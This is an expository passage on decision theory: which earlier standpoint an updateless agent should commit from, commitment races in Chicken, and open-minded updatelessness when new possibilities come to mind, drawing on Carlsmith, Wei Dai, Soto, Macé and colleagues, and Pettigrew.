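Even a perfect definition of a fair problem would not help an agent decide whether to bind herself. Under CDT, losing $1,000,000 to an unfair demon is as bad as losing it to a fair one. Considering only fair problems may be a sensible way to compare theories, but she has to choose a disposition for the world she expects to live in.

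### How far back to go

An agent who acts as if precommitted also needs to know which earlier probabilities to use. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a smaller version of the ordinary blackmail threat, in which a letter tells the agent to send $1,000 or lose $1,000,000. With probability 0.0009, the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs $900 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to an agent who is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer's mistake is about to cost her $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying, even though the error rate matters only from a standpoint before the letter arrived.

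An earlier standpoint generally lets the agent influence more predictions, but it takes away knowledge she could use to choose well. Suppose ordinary predictors and Schwarz's demons all scan an agent when she is twenty. At nineteen, she thinks she is equally likely to meet either kind. At thirty, she learns that ordinary predictors are ten times as common. At forty, she meets an ordinary one.

Given what she knew and could influence at nineteen, committing to two-boxing is better by $500 on average. At thirty-one, the scans are in the past, so CDT again favors two-boxing. One-boxing comes out ahead, by about $817,000, only if we combine what she could influence at nineteen with what she knew at thirty-one. She never had both at once, so she could never have committed to one-boxing for that reason.

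Carlsmith is sympathetic to following the policy one would have wanted to commit to, but he regards the lack of a specified earlier standpoint as a serious gap. He asks whether we should go back to childhood, or to a soul waiting to be born, and whether that soul would know basic facts about logic. People who have rejected the religion they grew up in may not want to follow a policy they would have chosen as believers. We could instead imagine a superintelligent version of the child, but we would then have to decide what to hide from it, such as the contents of the boxes.

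It is also unclear which policy an agent would choose from a suitable standpoint. A future hitchhiker might commit to paying the driver, or to refusing every ride so that her younger self would have less reason to wander into the desert. Carlsmith worries that an agent who has given up Guaranteed Payoffs has also lost a basic check on absurd policies. He concludes that he doesn't know how the approach is supposed to work, but not that it is mistaken.

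In some problems the choice of standpoint hardly matters. Carlsmith discusses a case called *XOR blackmail*, in which termites would do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. An accurate predictor writes to her if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter. Once the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying, because payment is evidence that the house is free of termites. But from any standpoint before the predictor acts, refusing is the better policy, whatever probability the agent gives to termites, because her policy doesn't affect whether she has them. A policy of paying loses her $1,000 when the house is sound, while a policy of refusing means she gets the letter only when she has termites and loses nothing beyond the damage. Commitments of this kind are much safer than a commitment about Newcomb's problem, where a small change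 in the earlier probabilities can change which policy is better.

### Races to commit

When agents can predict one another, they may have reasons to choose an early standpoint. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel gives the other a strong reason to swerve, so each wants to do this first, but if both do it, they crash.

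Wei Dai has described a problem for updateless agents that choose a policy after limited thought. An agent that thinks too little may choose terribly because its initial probabilities are poor, while one that thinks too long may work out what other agents have committed to and find itself adapting to them. If several developers are building AI systems, each has an incentive to give its system less initial thinking time than would otherwise be best, because the system could then commit sooner and the others might have to adapt to it. Dai said he would like to avoid such a race but didn't know how.

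In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto accepts that updateless choice is right for an agent who wants to maximize expected value by a given set of initial probabilities. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they would be stuck with bad initial probabilities and would coordinate less well. In a game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does avoids a crash but gives the other a reason to drive straight, while a driver who commits on a vague first impression may crash into someone who did the same.

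If an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to ignore, other agents can still influence that decision through what they let her learn, as long as it depends on what she has learned. Some participants in the discussion blamed bad reasoning instead, since a good policy can include sensible responses to new evidence. But it can include them only for evidence the agent was able to anticipate.

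### Possibilities the earlier self had not considered

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study what an updateless agent should do when she later becomes aware of a possibility she had never considered, as opposed to one she had considered and thought unlikely.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a perfect predictor, who moves first. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would drive on regardless, and drives on if it foresees that she would swerve in response. A "crazy" predictor drives on whatever she would do. If Alice gives probability *p* to the predictor being crazy, a policy of always driving on has an expected payoff of −10*p*. A policy of swerving when the predictor drives on has a payoff of −1, so it is better if *p* is above 10%.

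Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to drive on regardless and expects the predictor to swerve. When the predictor drives on, it occurs to her that it might be crazy. If she is *closed-minded*, she keeps to her plan. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the beginning, had she thought of them, and switches to the policy that would then have been best. If that probability is 20%, her original plan was worth −2 and swerving was worth −1, so she swerves.

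A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice will reconsider, it can drive on to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, although a normal predictor would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice and left her with 0. She could refuse to reconsider whenever reconsidering would expose her to exploitation, but she would then crash into any predictor that really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by her revised initial probabilities. They prefer following the policy. In the example this seems right, because by those probabilities Alice loses less on average by letting normal predictors exploit her than by risking a crash.

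Alice's decision depends on whether she should have given crazy predictors a probability above 10%, and there may be no definite answer. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, people who become aware of a new possibility keep the ratios between their credences in the old ones. The rule doesn't directly determine how much credence the new possibility deserves, which is what Alice needs to know. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew takes arguments that all support the same norms for responding to new evidence and applies them to growing awareness. He finds that they support several different norms, some apparently too weak and others too strong, and concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than it constrains our response to new evidence. Two reasonable people in Alice's position could therefore disagree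 about what they would have committed to.

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as letting the agent revise its probabilities in some ways without fully updating on evidence. This requires distinguishing the ideas an observation brings to mind from the hypotheses it supports. When the predictor drives on, Alice thinks of crazy predictors for the first time and also gets evidence that she has met one. Under the open-minded rule, she revises her initial probabilities to account for the new idea, but not for the evidence.

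An open-minded agent may also want to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest three reasons: open-mindedness may take more computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences she doesn't now endorse, or other agents may respond better to a fixed policy, perhaps because it is easier to simulate. If Alice expects mostly normal predictors, the third reason gives her grounds to bind herself before they examine her. They would then swerve, but her commitment would still hold if she later thought of a danger that made driving on a mistake.
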